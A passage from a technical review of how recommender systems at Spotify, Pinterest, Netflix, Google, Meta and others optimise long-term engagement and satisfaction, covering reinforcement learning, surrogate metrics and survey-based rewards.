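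Their solution was to track only the recommended show. For shows the listener has never tried, the score is

chance of listening if recommended × (1 + expected number of later days with the show)

where the later days are those within the 60-day window. If 10% of listeners would try a show and return to it on one later day, its score is 0.1 × 2 = 0.2. A show that only 6% would try, but to which they would return on six days, scores 0.06 × 7 = 0.42.

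Spotify already had a model for the chance of listening. To predict listening on later days, the researchers fitted a formula that links people's tastes to how often they return to a show, using data from people who had discovered each show anywhere in the app more than 60 days earlier. This made the error in the value estimates about 350 times smaller. Because error shrinks with the square root of the amount of data, a direct comparison of all podcast listening would need about 120,000 times as much data to be equally precise.

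Spotify first tested the score on a banner that recommended one show. It compared the old policy with the new policy and two variants of the new one, and for 63% of users the four did not all pick the same show. Among these users, the new policy led fewer people to try the show, but the average time spent on it over 60 days rose by 81%, and the number of days on which people played it rose by 32%. The median rose by a similar proportion to the average, so the gain was not due to a few devoted fans.

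A second test changed the ranking of a whole row of podcasts on the home screen for nine weeks. In week eight, users spent 1.7% more minutes listening to podcasts across the app. The number of users who had found a show they stuck with, meaning they listened to it for at least two hours over three or more days, rose by 5.4%. The gain in minutes built up over several weeks, so a short test would have underestimated it.

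The 1.7% is a better guide to the overall benefit than the 81%, which does not subtract any other listening that the recommended show replaced. Even the 1.7% excludes music, which people may have played less. Maystre and colleagues write of long-term satisfaction, but all of these results are measured in minutes, days or returns to a show. Choosing the same podcast week after week is better evidence of enjoyment than a single click, but it may also reflect habit, and the researchers explicitly aim to build listening habits.

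The full version of the formula also deals with credit assignment, the problem of deciding which recommendation deserves credit for a later outcome. It multiplies how much the recommendation raises the chance of listening today by how much listening today raises the number of later days with the show. Suppose a woman plays the same news podcast on 90% of mornings unprompted and on 92% when the app recommends it. The chance that she plays a show she has half forgotten is 5% without a recommendation and 15% with one. A system that predicts listening would recommend the news podcast. The formula credits that recommendation with only 2 percentage points, compared with 10 for the other show. For shows that people already know, Spotify had tested this approach only on past data, not in an experiment.

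### Adjusting the policy directly

Policy-gradient methods don't need to estimate values. They change the policy itself, making items more likely if good sessions followed them. The oldest of these methods is REINFORCE, which Chen and colleagues applied in 2019 to the retrieval stage of YouTube's recommender. A more recent version for music comes from researchers at the Russian technology company VK, Matveev, Baikalov and colleagues (2026), in *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction*. It learns from logged sessions in four steps:

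1. A neural network scores every track a for a user with listening history x. A formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities π(a | x) that add up to 1.
2. For each track in a logged session, the system adds up the discounted rewards from that track to the end of the session. This sum is the return, R.
3. It changes the network's parameters in the direction that makes the track more probable, by an amount proportional to R. In symbols, the change is proportional to R · ∇log π(a | x).
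4. It multiplies the change by a weight that corrects for the fact that an older policy chose the track.

The reward for a track is 1 for a like plus a tenth of the share that the user listened to, and the discount factor γ is 0.9 per track. Suppose a user hears one track to the end, skips the next at once, and then likes a third and hears all of it. The rewards are 0.1, 0 and 1.1, and the returns are 0.99, 0.99 and 1.1. The skipped track gets nearly as much credit as the liked one because it came just before it. Such accidents average out over millions of sessions, which is why the method needs so much data.

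The weight in step 4 is the off-policy correction. A log contains too many of the tracks that the old policy favoured and too few of those that the new one would choose. If the old policy showed a track 2% of the time and the new one would show it 6% of the time, each logged showing should count three times:

weight = π_new(a | x) / π_old(a | x)

The return also depends on later tracks, which the old policy also chose. An exact correction therefore multiplies the ratios for all the remaining steps. Ten ratios of 1.5 have a product of 58, and ten ratios of two thirds have a product of 0.02, so a handful of sessions would dominate the training. Chen and colleagues keep only the ratio for the current step, which is stable but does not correct for the difference in later choices. Matveev and colleagues keep up to ten ratios and cap the product at 0.5. Because the cap is below 1, the correction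 can reduce the influence of sessions that the new policy would be unlikely to produce, but it cannot give extra influence to those that the new policy favours.

Matveev and colleagues tested their method only on a public dataset of five billion past interactions with music, so they had to estimate how users would have responded to recommendations they never saw. One estimate reweights the logged rewards, another uses a model that predicts likes and listening, and a third combines the two. The new policy's estimated average return per session was 1.47, 0.54 and 0.63 respectively, compared with an actual average of 0.59 for the old policy. All three estimates were higher for REINFORCE than for a model trained only to predict which tracks people like or finish, though by margins of 10%, 0.2% and 2%. Dropping the off-policy correction lowered every estimate. Matveev and colleagues describe their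 goal as "long-term user satisfaction", but the reward covers only likes and listening within one session. Likes are a more explicit judgement than listening, but users gave likes to barely 1% of the tracks.

A recommender can use RL without optimizing for results over even a single session. Matveev and colleagues point out that some deployed recommenders, including Kuaishou's OneRec, use RL mainly to make their choices agree with a separate ranking model.

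### Pinterest's rewards for later actions

Pinterest decided against policy gradients because they are hard to train and to use across different parts of an app. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (Wang, Ryzner et al., 2026) describes a simpler method. For each "pin", an image that a user can open or save, the system adds up what the user did later in the session, such as downloading or saving other pins, giving less weight to actions further from that pin. An ordinary prediction model learns to predict this sum, and the prediction becomes one more term in the ranking score. The sum is a return like the one in REINFORCE, so the model estimates a Q-value for the existing policy. Using that estimate to rank pins resembles Meta's one-step improvement.

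These later actions happen within minutes and are far more common than a measurable change in retention. In three- to four-week tests on the home feed, rewarding later downloads and screenshots raised the number of "successful sessions" by 0.36% and weekly active users by about 0.1%. A session is successful if it includes at least one action such as a search, a save or opening a pin. A similar reward raised weekly active users by 0.11% when Pinterest used it to rank notifications.

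Wang and colleagues also added a penalty for pins that people opened and left within one second. It improved home feed results, but over a longer period, less active users engaged less and returned less often. It had also drawn activity away from other parts of the app. A second version lowered the threshold to half a second for less active users. In a month-long test, successful sessions rose by 0.16% and total time by 0.35%, and people hid and reported fewer pins.

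The results for the first version show the value of long tests, since a company that looked only at the home feed would have kept that version. The fall in hiding and reporting is the closest that these deployed tests come to evidence from users' own judgements. Pinterest's other results count active users or behaviour such as sessions, saves, clicks, downloads and time spent. Weekly active users do measure retention, but the paper reports no survey that asked people whether they were glad to have come back.

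### Simulators that contain the answer

Some researchers avoid the log's limits and the need for live tests by training on simulated users. *LLM-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term User Satisfaction in Interactive Recommendation* (Xia, Peng and Wang, 2026) combines RL with a large language model. Based on the kinds of content a user has seen, the language model chooses the categories for the next list, and an RL policy picks items within them. After each session, the language model writes a short reflection on what went well or badly. The system includes some of these reflections in later prompts, mostly those from sessions with high rewards.

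Xia and colleagues tested the method in a simulator based on logs from Kuaishou. A session could last up to 20 steps, and the reward was clicks. On one of two datasets, the method collected a total reward of 12.3 per session, compared with 9.8 for the best alternative. The reward per step was nearly the same (0.719 and 0.720), so the whole gain came from longer sessions, which lasted 17.2 steps instead of 13.5. The method also had the highest total on the other dataset, although several alternatives earned more per step.

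The researchers added a rule to this simulator that shortens the simulated user's session by one step each time two consecutive lists contain items from the same category. The language model's task is to vary the categories. The experiment therefore shows that the method can satisfy this rule. The rule is based on the assumption that repetition bores people and makes them leave, which may often be true, but a person planning a kitchen might want three lists of kitchens in a row. "Long-term user satisfaction" here means simulated clicks and session length within at most 20 steps, and no real user took part.

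A simulator that learns its rules from data has a milder version of the same problem. Matveev and colleagues' system simulates several possible continuations of a session, scores them with the model that predicts likes and listening, and plays the first track of the highest-scoring one. The estimated return rose as the system tried more continuations. But the same model both chose and scored the continuations, so its errors would raise the estimate as reliably as real improvements would. The researchers acknowledge that the higher estimate is not independent evidence of a better policy. Zou and colleagues also train FeedRec partly on simulated users, to keep its value estimates stable.

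### The cost of exploration

Correcting a simulator's mistakes requires interactions with real users, who have to put up with any bad recommendations. Zou and colleagues consider it impractical to train a policy from scratch on a live service, because an immature policy would need a huge number of interactions and would annoy people. A long horizon increases the risk, because a bad experiment may go unnoticed for weeks and can lose users for good.

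Learning from logs doesn't remove the need to explore. If the old policy never showed an item to a certain kind of user, the log has no responses to reweight, and the ratio in the off-policy correction would require dividing by zero. Maystre and colleagues therefore assume that the existing policy gives every eligible item at least a small chance of being shown. Even then, a log from a feed with occasional random items provides little evidence of how users would respond to a feed that differs in every item for a year. A user who responds well to one long documentary among twenty short clips might dislike a feed made up entirely of documentaries, or might come to prefer it after a month.

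The deployed systems stay close to existing ones. Meta limited the new term to 8% of an ad's score, Spotify kept its model of immediate listening and multiplied it by a second prediction, and Pinterest chose weights that left immediate engagement unchanged. This caution protects users from bad experiments and companies from lost revenue, but it also limited the tests to improvements near a policy that engineers had already tuned for engagement.

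## Predicting long-run outcomes from early signals

Pinterest and Spotify want people to keep coming back, but neither company trained its recommender on retention itself. Retention changes too slowly, and for too many reasons, to be a useful training signal for choosing which items to show. In *Surrogate for Long-Term User Experience in Recommender Systems*, Wang, Sharma and colleagues (2022) followed 2 million occasional users of a recommendation platform that serves billions of people. Only 2.3% became frequent visitors within five months, and the median time to do so was 14 weeks. Some took less than a month, while others visited more, then less, then more again. Each of them saw a great many recommendations along the way, and hardly any single recommendation can have made much difference.

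Engineers therefore look for a surrogate, an early signal that predicts the slow outcome. Clinical trials do the same when the real outcome takes too long, as Maystre and colleagues point out. A trial might measure blood pressure, for example, instead of waiting for strokes. The usual method, the surrogate index, combines several early signals:

1. Analysts take old logs and fit a model f that predicts the long-run outcome Y, such as whether a user is still active after six months, from early signals S, such as clicks and visits in the first week.
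2. They run a short experiment with a new feed and compute f(S) for every user in both groups.
3. They subtract the control group's average from the new feed's. The difference is the predicted long-run effect.

### When a surrogate is valid

Let T be the treatment, with T = 1 for the new feed and T = 0 for the old one. The surrogate is valid if

E[Y | T, S] = E[Y | S]

The assumption is that once we know a user's early signals, learning which feed she had does not change our forecast of whether she will stay. *Long-term Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning* (2024) writes a version of this for recommenders as q(x, a, s) = q(x, s), where q is the expected long-term reward from a user with context x who saw item a and responded with s. This is a strong assumption because, if a man watches a film to the end, his later visits must not depend on whether he loved it or finished it out of stubbornness.

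The method also needs comparability, meaning that the link between early signals and later outcomes is the same in the old logs as in the new experiment.

It might seem enough that the feed affects retention only through the early signals. Chen (2026), in *When Do Surrogate Metrics Work?*, gives a small counterexample:

S = T + U

Y = S + U

For example, U could be free time, which the company does not observe, S visits this week, and Y visits next month. The new feed adds one visit this week, and that visit adds one next month, so the true effect on Y is 1. Under the old feed, S equals U, so Y = S + U = 2S. A model trained on old logs would therefore predict that an extra visit this week adds two next month. Half of that predicted increase is due to free time, which the new feed does not create.

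A surrogate that meets the condition for retention may still not predict satisfaction. An early signal that perfectly predicted the evening visits of the woman with the drama serial would be a valid surrogate for her retention, even though she later wished she had spent those evenings differently.

### A slope that misleads

Suppose an app has two kinds of users. Loyal users click 10 times a week, and 90% of them stay. Casual users click twice a week, and 50% stay. A line fitted to these data has a slope of (90 − 50)/(10 − 2) = 5 percentage points of retention per weekly click. The company then tests a sensational feed that gets two more clicks a week from everybody. The model predicts a gain of 10 points, but a long experiment finds a loss of 3. If the loss is the same for both kinds of users, the results look like this:

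| Users | Clicks, old feed | Stay, old feed | Clicks, new feed | Predicted to stay | Actually stay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loyal | 10 | 90% | 12 | 100% | 87% |
| Casual | 2 | 50% | 4 | 60% | 47% |

Retention on the new feed is 13 points lower than we would predict from clicks. Knowing which feed a user had therefore improves the forecast even when we already know her clicks, which violates the validity condition.

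Loyal users click a lot because they like the app, but the model treats their loyalty as an effect of clicking. It also leaves out the irritation that sensational headlines cause, because clicks don't record it. Fitting separate models for loyal and casual users would correct only the first error, and ten times as much data wouldn't correct either one.

Statistical adjustments often fail in practice. In a 21-month experiment, the music service Pandora varied how many ads people heard, and researchers compared the results with estimates from ordinary usage data. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports that even methods with many control variables were often wrong, sometimes about whether the effect was positive or negative. The paper summarises a workshop of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities.

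Most of the experts thought that a complete reversal, with a short-run gain and a long-run loss, is rare. They expected reversals mainly when a company changes prices, pushes game players too hard to spend money, or changes how it ranks content by quality. The last of these matters most for feeds. Facebook withheld most of its quality filters, including its filter against clickbait, from a random group of users. After a month, these users were more active than everyone else by most measures, but after two years they were less active. When Facebook limited notifications to relevant ones, time on the platform fell at first but was higher than in the control group after a year. YouTube's demotion of tabloid videos had lowered watch time by 0.5% after three weeks but eventually raised it.

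### What Google's users learned about ads

The classic measurement of such a reversal comes from advertising. Showing more ads on a search page can bring in more money immediately, but people who keep seeing poor ads learn to ignore them, which is known as ads blindness. In *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015) explain how they measured this effect on Google's search page.

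Running an A/B test for several months is not enough to isolate the effect of learning, because the immediate effect of the extra ads varies with the season and with other changes to the system, and this variation can be larger than the effect of learning. The researchers therefore showed one group the ordinary page and another group a page with different ads for months, then added a "post-period" in which both groups saw the same page. Any difference in how often the groups clicked on ads during the post-period had to come from what they had learned earlier.

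A post-period gives no results until the treatment ends. Hohnhold and colleagues tracked the learning as it happened by running a second experiment that showed page B to a new random set of users every day. (Google counted each browser cookie as a user.) These users had almost always seen page A before. Each day, they and the long-running group saw the same page B, so the difference between the two groups measured what the long-running group had learned from weeks of seeing it.

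Suppose page A has two ads, and users click on each one in 3% of searches, or 6 clicks per 100 searches. Page B has three ads. Users who are new to page B click on each ad in 2.6% of searches, or 7.8 clicks per 100, which is 30% more than page A. After three months of seeing page B, users click on each ad in only 1.9% of searches, or 5.7 clicks per 100, which is 5% fewer than page A. A two-week test would have missed most of this decline. These numbers are invented, but their direction matches the researchers' conclusion that "more ads equals more money" is misguided in the long run.

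Across ten changes to the ads system, people's willingness to click moved towards a new level along a curve of roughly this form:

learned change after t days = L · (1 − e^(−kt))

L is the eventual change and k is the speed of learning, which was about the same for all ten. In the full paper, *Focus on the Long-Term* (Hohnhold and O'Brien, 2015), the researchers attribute the changes to the quality of the ads that people had previously seen or clicked on. They measured quality by how relevant the ad was and how good the page it linked to was, and used such short-term measures to predict long-run effects. They fitted this surrogate to experiments rather than to differences between users. But each data point took about three months to collect, so they had very few, and they found changes to the page's design much harder to predict than changes to the ads.

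Google used the findings to cut the number of ads on mobile search by about half over two years. Hohnhold and colleagues report that this benefited both users and the business. The evidence that users were happier is indirect, since the experiments measured ad clicks rather than users' opinions.

### Behaviours that predict more frequent visits

Wang and colleagues looked for surrogates in the behaviour of their 2 million occasional users. They divided 20 weeks of logs into fortnights and, for each user, calculated:

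- how varied the topics were, after sorting all items into 10,000 topics
- how often the user repeated an item
- what share of items the user finished or spent a long time on
- what share of topics the user kept returning to
- how much time passed between worthwhile visits to the home page, the search page and the pages for single items

The researchers then trained a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, to predict who would be a frequent visitor five months later. The model used each person's behaviour in the second fortnight and the change since the first. Given one person who became a frequent visitor and one who did not, it ranked the future frequent visitor higher 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. To check that the model was not just picking out heavier users, the researchers repeated the analysis within groups of people who had consumed similar numbers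 of items. The figure fell to between 57% and 63%. Variety of topics and quick returns to the home page remained among the best predictors across these groups.

Wang and colleagues argue that a behaviour is more likely to be a cause if it predicts the outcome in many different groups of users. This helps rule out chance correlations, but a confounder such as free time could produce the same pattern in every group. People who became frequent visitors explored more topics but also concentrated more on their favourites, and the share of topics they kept returning to rose from 15% to 47%. The logs alone were therefore not enough to tell whether encouraging variety would bring people back.

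To find out, the researchers put each behaviour into the reward of a recommender trained with REINFORCE. They measured variety by entropy, D = −Σ pᵢ·log(pᵢ), where pᵢ is the share of a person's recent items that belong to topic i. The new reward was

reward = original reward × exp[5 · (D after the item − D before it)]

Suppose a woman has recently watched eight cooking videos and two on gardening, so D is 0.50. Another cooking video would lower D to 0.47, and the system would multiply the reward for that video by 0.88. Another gardening video would raise D to 0.59 and have a multiplier of 1.5. A first video on astronomy would raise D to 0.76 and have a multiplier of 3.7. The system gets no reward for a video she ignores, however unusual its topic.

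In live tests, this reward increased the number of topics people consumed, a measure of overall enjoyment and a proxy for long-term visiting. The gains grew during the experiment. In a separate test, an item received eleven times its original reward if the user consumed it and soon made another worthwhile visit to the home page. Visits became more frequent, mainly among people who had visited rarely.

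These tests are much better evidence than the correlations because random assignment rules out free time as an explanation. They still don't show whether users are satisfied. The researchers assume that people with a better experience return more often, and a quick return to the home page is itself a form of retention.

### Netflix's reward engineering

Netflix doesn't rely on one formula for its proxy reward. Pan and colleagues describe a cycle they call reward engineering. The team forms a hypothesis about what a certain behaviour reveals, writes a new reward, trains a policy on it and runs an A/B test. The reward is a function of what a member did with a title, for example

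r(user, item) = f(play, complete, thumb)

Some of these responses arrive weeks later, so Netflix predicts the missing ones from what it has already observed. Suppose a play is worth 0.2, finishing the series 0.5 and a thumbs-up 0.3. A member has watched one episode, and the models' predictions are a 40% chance that she finishes and a 10% chance that she gives a thumbs-up. The title's reward is 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.43, and the policy can learn from this estimate the same day. If she finishes the series two weeks later, and the predicted chance of a thumbs-up rises to 30%, the reward becomes 0.79.

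Pan and colleagues acknowledge that the predictions use only early behaviour, so they add no new information about what members think. They help because people can discuss and adjust a simple rule about finishing and thumbs more easily than a complicated function of the first day's viewing. But the prediction models can be wrong in the same way as the line fitted to loyal and casual users. If members usually finish series they binge on the first evening, the model will predict that they will finish a series whose first episode ends on a cliffhanger, even if the rest is dull.

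### Updating a belief as evidence arrives

Spotify's "impatient bandits" also use early evidence, but they track how uncertain it is. The goal is to identify which newly released podcasts people will stick with. The reward is the number of days on which a listener plays a show in the 59 days after discovering it.

McDonald, Maystre and colleagues (2023), in the original *Impatient Bandits* paper, start from a belief based on earlier podcasts: how many days people listen on average, how much this varies between shows, and how closely early listening predicts later listening. Each day's data then adjust the belief about a new show. For a single early signal, the adjustment is

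new estimate = old estimate + K · (observed signal − expected signal)

K = cov(r, e) / (var(e) + noise/n)

Here r is a show's average number of listening days over the whole period, e is its average in the first week, and n is the number of listeners so far. Suppose earlier shows averaged 3.5 days in total and 1.5 in the first week, with cov(r, e) = 0.42, var(e) = 0.16 and a noise of 1.6. If a new show's first ten listeners average 1.9 days in the first week, K is 1.3, so the estimate rises from 3.5 to 4.0 days. If a thousand listeners had the same average, K would be 2.6 and the estimate 4.5. The real system does this for all 59 days at once, so the estimate improves as listeners move from their first week to their second.

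For each show, the system draws one random value from a probability distribution for how good the show is, then recommends the show with the highest value. This method, Thompson sampling, sometimes recommends shows whose quality is uncertain but soon stops recommending those that are almost certainly worse than others.

In Spotify's data, eight days of listening by a large audience explained half of the variation between shows, and a month explained 95%. McDonald and colleagues then tested their "impatient bandit" in a simulation of 180 days of recommendations, using logged data on 200 shows. A bandit that used only whether listeners returned the day after discovering a show did about as well in the first month but then settled on a few inferior shows. One that used only complete results did badly because it had no data to learn from for the first 60 days. The impatient bandit came closer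 than either to a hypothetical system that received every result immediately.

In a follow-up paper, Zhang and colleagues describe early signals as imperfect leading indicators rather than as perfect surrogates, as some other methods do. This lets the system correct early errors. If a new kind of show starts well and then loses its listeners, the early forecast will be wrong, but data from later days will correct it. This only works because the true outcome, days of listening, eventually appears in the log. Satisfaction never appears there, so a forecast of satisfaction can't be corrected in this way.

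### Checking surrogates across many experiments

A company that has run many experiments can check whether changes that raised an early signal also raised the long-run outcome. The simplest surrogate is the early value of the outcome itself, such as daily use in the first week as a surrogate for daily use after six months. Sigerson and colleagues report that it is often hard to do better with more elaborate surrogates. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool* (2023) tested forecasts of this type on 200 A/B tests at Netflix. Netflix would also have launched 79% of the changes selected using the forecasts after seeing two months of data. The forecasts identified 65% of all the changes worth launching by that standard, although two months is a short time for judging a subscription.

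Comparisons across experiments can also mislead when groups differ by chance. Suppose a change does nothing, but 51% of one group happen to be loyal users, compared with 50% of the other. With the numbers from the earlier example, the first group will average 0.08 more clicks per week and its retention will be 0.4 points higher. Dividing the retention difference by the click difference again gives 5 points per click. Over hundreds of experiments with small effects, such chance differences can make a useless surrogate look excellent.

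Chou, Gray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments*, avoid this by splitting each experiment's users at random into two parts. They choose the winning version from early signals in one part and measure its long-run outcome in the other, so a chance surplus of loyal users in the first part does not carry over to the second. Applied to 123 past tests at Netflix, the method indicated that a new proxy and launch rule would have increased total gains in the company's main long-run metric by about 33%. The evidence was inconclusive, with p-values between 0.07 and 0.09, but the change required few resources and Netflix adopted it.

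*Many Hands Make Light Work* (Hartog, Lei and colleagues, 2026) predicts long-run effects directly from earlier effects, using 196 experiments from the delivery company DoorDash. For a new experiment, the method selects past ones whose effects developed similarly over the first 20 days, then fits a regression to forecast the effect on day 55. Because it compares effects and not people, stable differences between loyal and casual users largely cancel out. It also doesn't assume that a treatment stops mattering after the first weeks, an assumption that rarely holds for a permanent change to a feed. But a sensational feed and a better one might have the same effects for the first 20 days, and the method would then give both the same forecast unless analysts also matched experiments by the type of change.

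A further option is to wait for some real outcomes and use them to correct the forecast. In the method that Chen recommends, prediction-powered inference, the estimate is

effect among users with known outcomes + λ · (predicted effect among all users − predicted effect among users with known outcomes)

where λ determines how much the predictions count. Suppose the outcomes for a random fifth of users are known, and the sensational feed has lowered their retention by 2.5 points. The surrogate predicts a gain of 10.5 points for them and 10 for everyone. With λ = 1, the estimate is −2.5 + (10 − 10.5) = −3. The surrogate's large error appears in both predictions and cancels out. This requires users with known outcomes to be typical of the rest. The first people to join an experiment may not be.

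Chen also shows that testing for an invalid surrogate is unreliable. In data from a marketing experiment with 64,000 customers, the surrogate index was off by 25%, and its 95% confidence intervals contained the true effect only 7% of the time. A statistical check detected the problem in only 11% of trials, though it did detect the problem in an experiment with 14 million users. A company can therefore be misled by an error that the check misses.

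### Why optimising a surrogate can make it fail

Validation tests a surrogate on past changes, but a recommender trained to maximise the surrogate can raise it in new ways. Suppose all of a company's past experiments made the feed more relevant, and each extra weekly click raised retention by 2 points, so clicks were a valid surrogate for those changes. The company now trains a system to maximise clicks. One policy improves relevance further, which adds half a click and raises retention by 1 point. Another uses sensational headlines, which adds 2 clicks but lowers retention by 3 points. The surrogate predicts retention gains of 1 and 4 points, so the system selects the headlines.

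This goes beyond the selection on error in a fixed pool of items, because the relationship between clicks and retention itself changes. A participant in the workshop described a similar case. A company might find that people who are active on day 7 tend to be active on day 60, and then send everyone a notification every seven days. Activity on day 7 would rise, but it would no longer mean that people had found a reason to return.

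Pan and colleagues report a milder version of this problem at Netflix, where a better model often earns a higher proxy reward while measures of long-term satisfaction in A/B tests stay flat or get worse. They attribute this to the reward and adjust it until the better model also does well in the tests. Wang and colleagues' home-page reward carries a similar risk, because a cliffhanger can bring someone back as quickly as a good documentary. Their test also found an increase in "satisfied consumptions", which is some evidence that the problem did not occur there, but a system that optimised the reward harder might still find items that bring people back without satisfying them.

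Companies are less likely to be misled by a surrogate if they use it only for the kind of change they tested it on and repeat the tests as their products change. However, their records of long experiments include few obvious failures, because companies usually stop experiments that look bad early on. This makes the records a biased guide. The workshop's participants thought even a few long experiments are often worth running. Facebook could measure the value of its clickbait filter only because it had left some users without one for two years.

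## Learning the reward from surveys and human comparisons

Logs of user behaviour don't record satisfaction, so a company that wants to reward it has to collect people's judgements and use a small number of them to derive a reward for billions of recommendations. Most companies that do this ask users about single items and train a model to predict the answers. A second approach, made popular by language-model developers, is to train the model on comparisons in which a person or a program marks the better of two alternatives.

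### Google's satisfaction model

*Reward Shaping for User Satisfaction in a REINFORCE Recommender* (2021) describes how Christakopoulou, Xu and colleagues at Google added survey answers to a recommender that learns by policy gradient. The platform surveys all its users at the same rate. Each survey asks how satisfying one item from the user's recent history was, on a scale from 1 to 5. Users answer only about 2% of surveys, so the platform has one answer for every few thousand recorded engagements.

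The researchers first checked whether they needed the surveys. Among more than two million rated items, people had typically finished a larger share of an item when they rated it highly. But people who had finished the same share of an item often gave it very different ratings, so completion could not replace the surveys.

To fill in the missing answers, they trained an imputation model, which predicts what a user would have said about an item nobody asked her about:

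1. The recommender already describes each user's history and context by one list of numbers and each item by another. The imputation model takes both lists as its input.
2. From the answered surveys, it learns to predict the probability of a 4 or a 5, the ratings that the company's user studies had linked to satisfaction.
3. Training on surveys changes only the imputation model's own parameters, so a few odd answers can't disturb what the recommender has learned from engagement.
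4. For each item a user engaged with, the system multiplies the engagement reward by the predicted probability. If the probability is below 0.75, the reward is zero.
5. The policy learns from this combined reward. It starts with engagement alone and switches once the imputation model is reasonably accurate.

In the watch-time example, viewers watched video C for 12 minutes but only 30% were satisfied, while they watched video B for 4.9 minutes on average and 80% were satisfied. If watch time is the engagement reward, C scores higher. Multiplying watch time by the chance of satisfaction gives 3.6 for C and 3.9 for B, so B scores slightly higher, but C could overtake it by holding viewers for 14 minutes. The cut-off prevents this by setting C's reward to zero. In the live test, multiplying without a cut-off reduced unsatisfying engagement but did not significantly increase satisfying engagement.

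Above the cut-off, the reward still depends on length. A half-hour video with a 76% chance of satisfying the viewer gets a reward of 22.8, while a six-minute video with a 95% chance gets 5.7. A regretted item gets zero rather than a negative reward, so the policy isn't penalised for showing one that keeps the user around for further rewarded items.

Most of the answers were 4s and 5s. If 85% of answers are positive, a model that predicts satisfaction for every item is right 85% of the time but useless for ranking. Christakopoulou and colleagues therefore made each negative answer count several times in training, then corrected the predictions for the distortion this causes. If negative answers count three times, the model learns odds of satisfaction that are a third of the true odds. Without the correction, it would predict 60% when the true chance is 82%, which would fall below the cut-off,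 and the system would wrongly set the reward to zero.

Data about the user alone predicted the answers as well as all the data about the item did, and combining the two predicted them better than either did alone. This may be partly because some people rate everything highly. A model that learns this habit becomes more accurate without learning anything about which item to show them.

The researchers tested the new reward for over a month in one of the models that retrieve candidates for the platform. Five-star survey answers rose by 0.48%, and one- and two-star answers fell by 1.89%. Survey answers are rare, so the main measure came from a separate model that predicts satisfaction. By that measure, satisfying engagement rose by 0.23% and unsatisfying engagement fell by 0.93%. The best independent evidence is the fall in dislikes (1.11%) and dismissals (3.03%), because the prediction model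 had not used either signal. The gains are small, but the change affected only one of several sources of candidates.

### Who answers, and about which items

Christakopoulou and colleagues suspect that people are more willing to rate items they loved. Suppose a platform surveys 10,000 users, of whom 6,000 are satisfied. If 2.5% of the satisfied users answer but only 1.25% of the others do, the platform gets 150 positive answers and 50 negative ones. It would then estimate that 75% of users are satisfied, when the true figure is 60%.

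Weighting survey answers corrects only for differences between users that the company can observe. If users under 25 answer half as often as everyone else, the company can count each of their answers twice. But this would not correct for satisfied and dissatisfied users answering at different rates if both groups have the same mix of ages.

The choice of which items to survey also matters. Google's survey covers only items that people engaged with. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a survey at Kuaishou, where a question at the bottom of the screen asks viewers whether they are satisfied with the video. The question appears only after the viewer has watched for seven seconds or reached the halfway point. This gives people time to form an opinion, but someone who swipes away a repulsive video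 after two seconds cannot rate it. Kuaishou shows the question on about 0.5% of views and less than 2% of those get an answer, so it collects fewer than one answer per 10,000 views.

*USM* (2024) describes TikTok's survey model, which corrects for who answers and which videos the app chose to show. The model is meant to limit bad experiences rather than find the most satisfying videos. After its launch, reports fell by 1.75%, dislikes by 2.57%, and the rate at which survey respondents called videos inappropriate by 2.06%. Respondents who tap an answer at random remain a problem for the model.

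### The wording of the question

Much of what outsiders know about such surveys comes from a one-day workshop with 18 participants, including staff from seven large platforms. Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024) summarise the workshop in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* and add evidence from publications and leaked documents. Five of the seven platforms were already predicting users' answers to questions about individual items.

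Participants had often found that people answer "Does this post make you angry?" differently from a question about whether the post would make other people angry. Participants also found it hard to get ratings below 4 on a five-point scale. "Worth your time" is a low bar, so asking whether a post meets it does little to separate good posts from excellent ones. YouTube has used a scale with one negative option, "not good", and four positive ones, up to "absolutely outstanding".

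A company can also choose the wording to get the answers it wants. Several platforms tried different questions until they found one whose answers agreed with their existing measures of quality. Former Facebook employees have claimed that the company asked whether posts were "good for the world" because the answers matched other measures of misinformation. A survey chosen this way can give some legitimacy to a controversial decision to rank posts lower, but it mainly confirms a judgement the company had already made.

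Even when a survey question is good, predictions of users' answers are weak. Stray, who co-wrote the review, said in an interview with Hendrix (2024), *Ranking Content On Signals Other Than User Engagement*, that predicting a user's answer takes the same technology as predicting whether she will click. But models have far more clicks than survey answers to learn from. One platform at the workshop reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers. If both follow a normal distribution, the item with the highest prediction out of a thousand has an expected answer only 0.65 standard deviations above average. With perfect predictions, the figure would be 3.2. Ranking by predicted answers is better than choosing at random, but it is subject to selection on error, just as ranking by clicks is.

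### Asking people whether they will come back

For Meta's *Retentive Relevance* (2026), Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues asked people who had just seen a recommended video how likely they were to return to the platform "to view more posts like this". They collected 63,708 answers in 18 countries. They asked other users either whether the video matched their interests or whether it was worth their time. The surveys appeared at random, including after skipped videos, which avoids a gap in Google's and Kuaishou's data.

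The researchers then built a model to predict who would watch videos on the platform the next day. They started with data on users' behaviour and background and added the answers to one question at a time:

| Data used for the forecast | Correct forecasts, all users | Correct forecasts, users with little history |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour and background | 78.0% | 73.0% |
| Plus "likely to return" | 83.0% | 76.0% |
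| Plus "worth your time" | 78.0% | 73.2% |
| Plus "matches your interests" | 78.2% | 73.1% |

Only the question about returning produced a statistically significant improvement. Unsurprisingly, asking people whether they will return helps to predict whether they do. The result for "worth your time" is more revealing, because people's judgement of a video's worth did not significantly improve the forecast. One video may matter too little to affect the next day. The result is also consistent with people returning out of habit, compulsion or a lack of alternatives, reasons that *Hesitation and Tolerance in Recommender Systems* (2024) lists. Someone who opens the app every night out of habit could truthfully say she is very likely to return.

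Meta used the answers to train a model that estimates, for any user and video, the probability p of a positive answer. The model then adjusts the ordinary ranking score:

- If p is above 0.76, the video gets a fixed bonus.
- If p is below 0.38, the video loses β · (0.38 − p), where engineers choose β.
- Between these values, the score stays the same.

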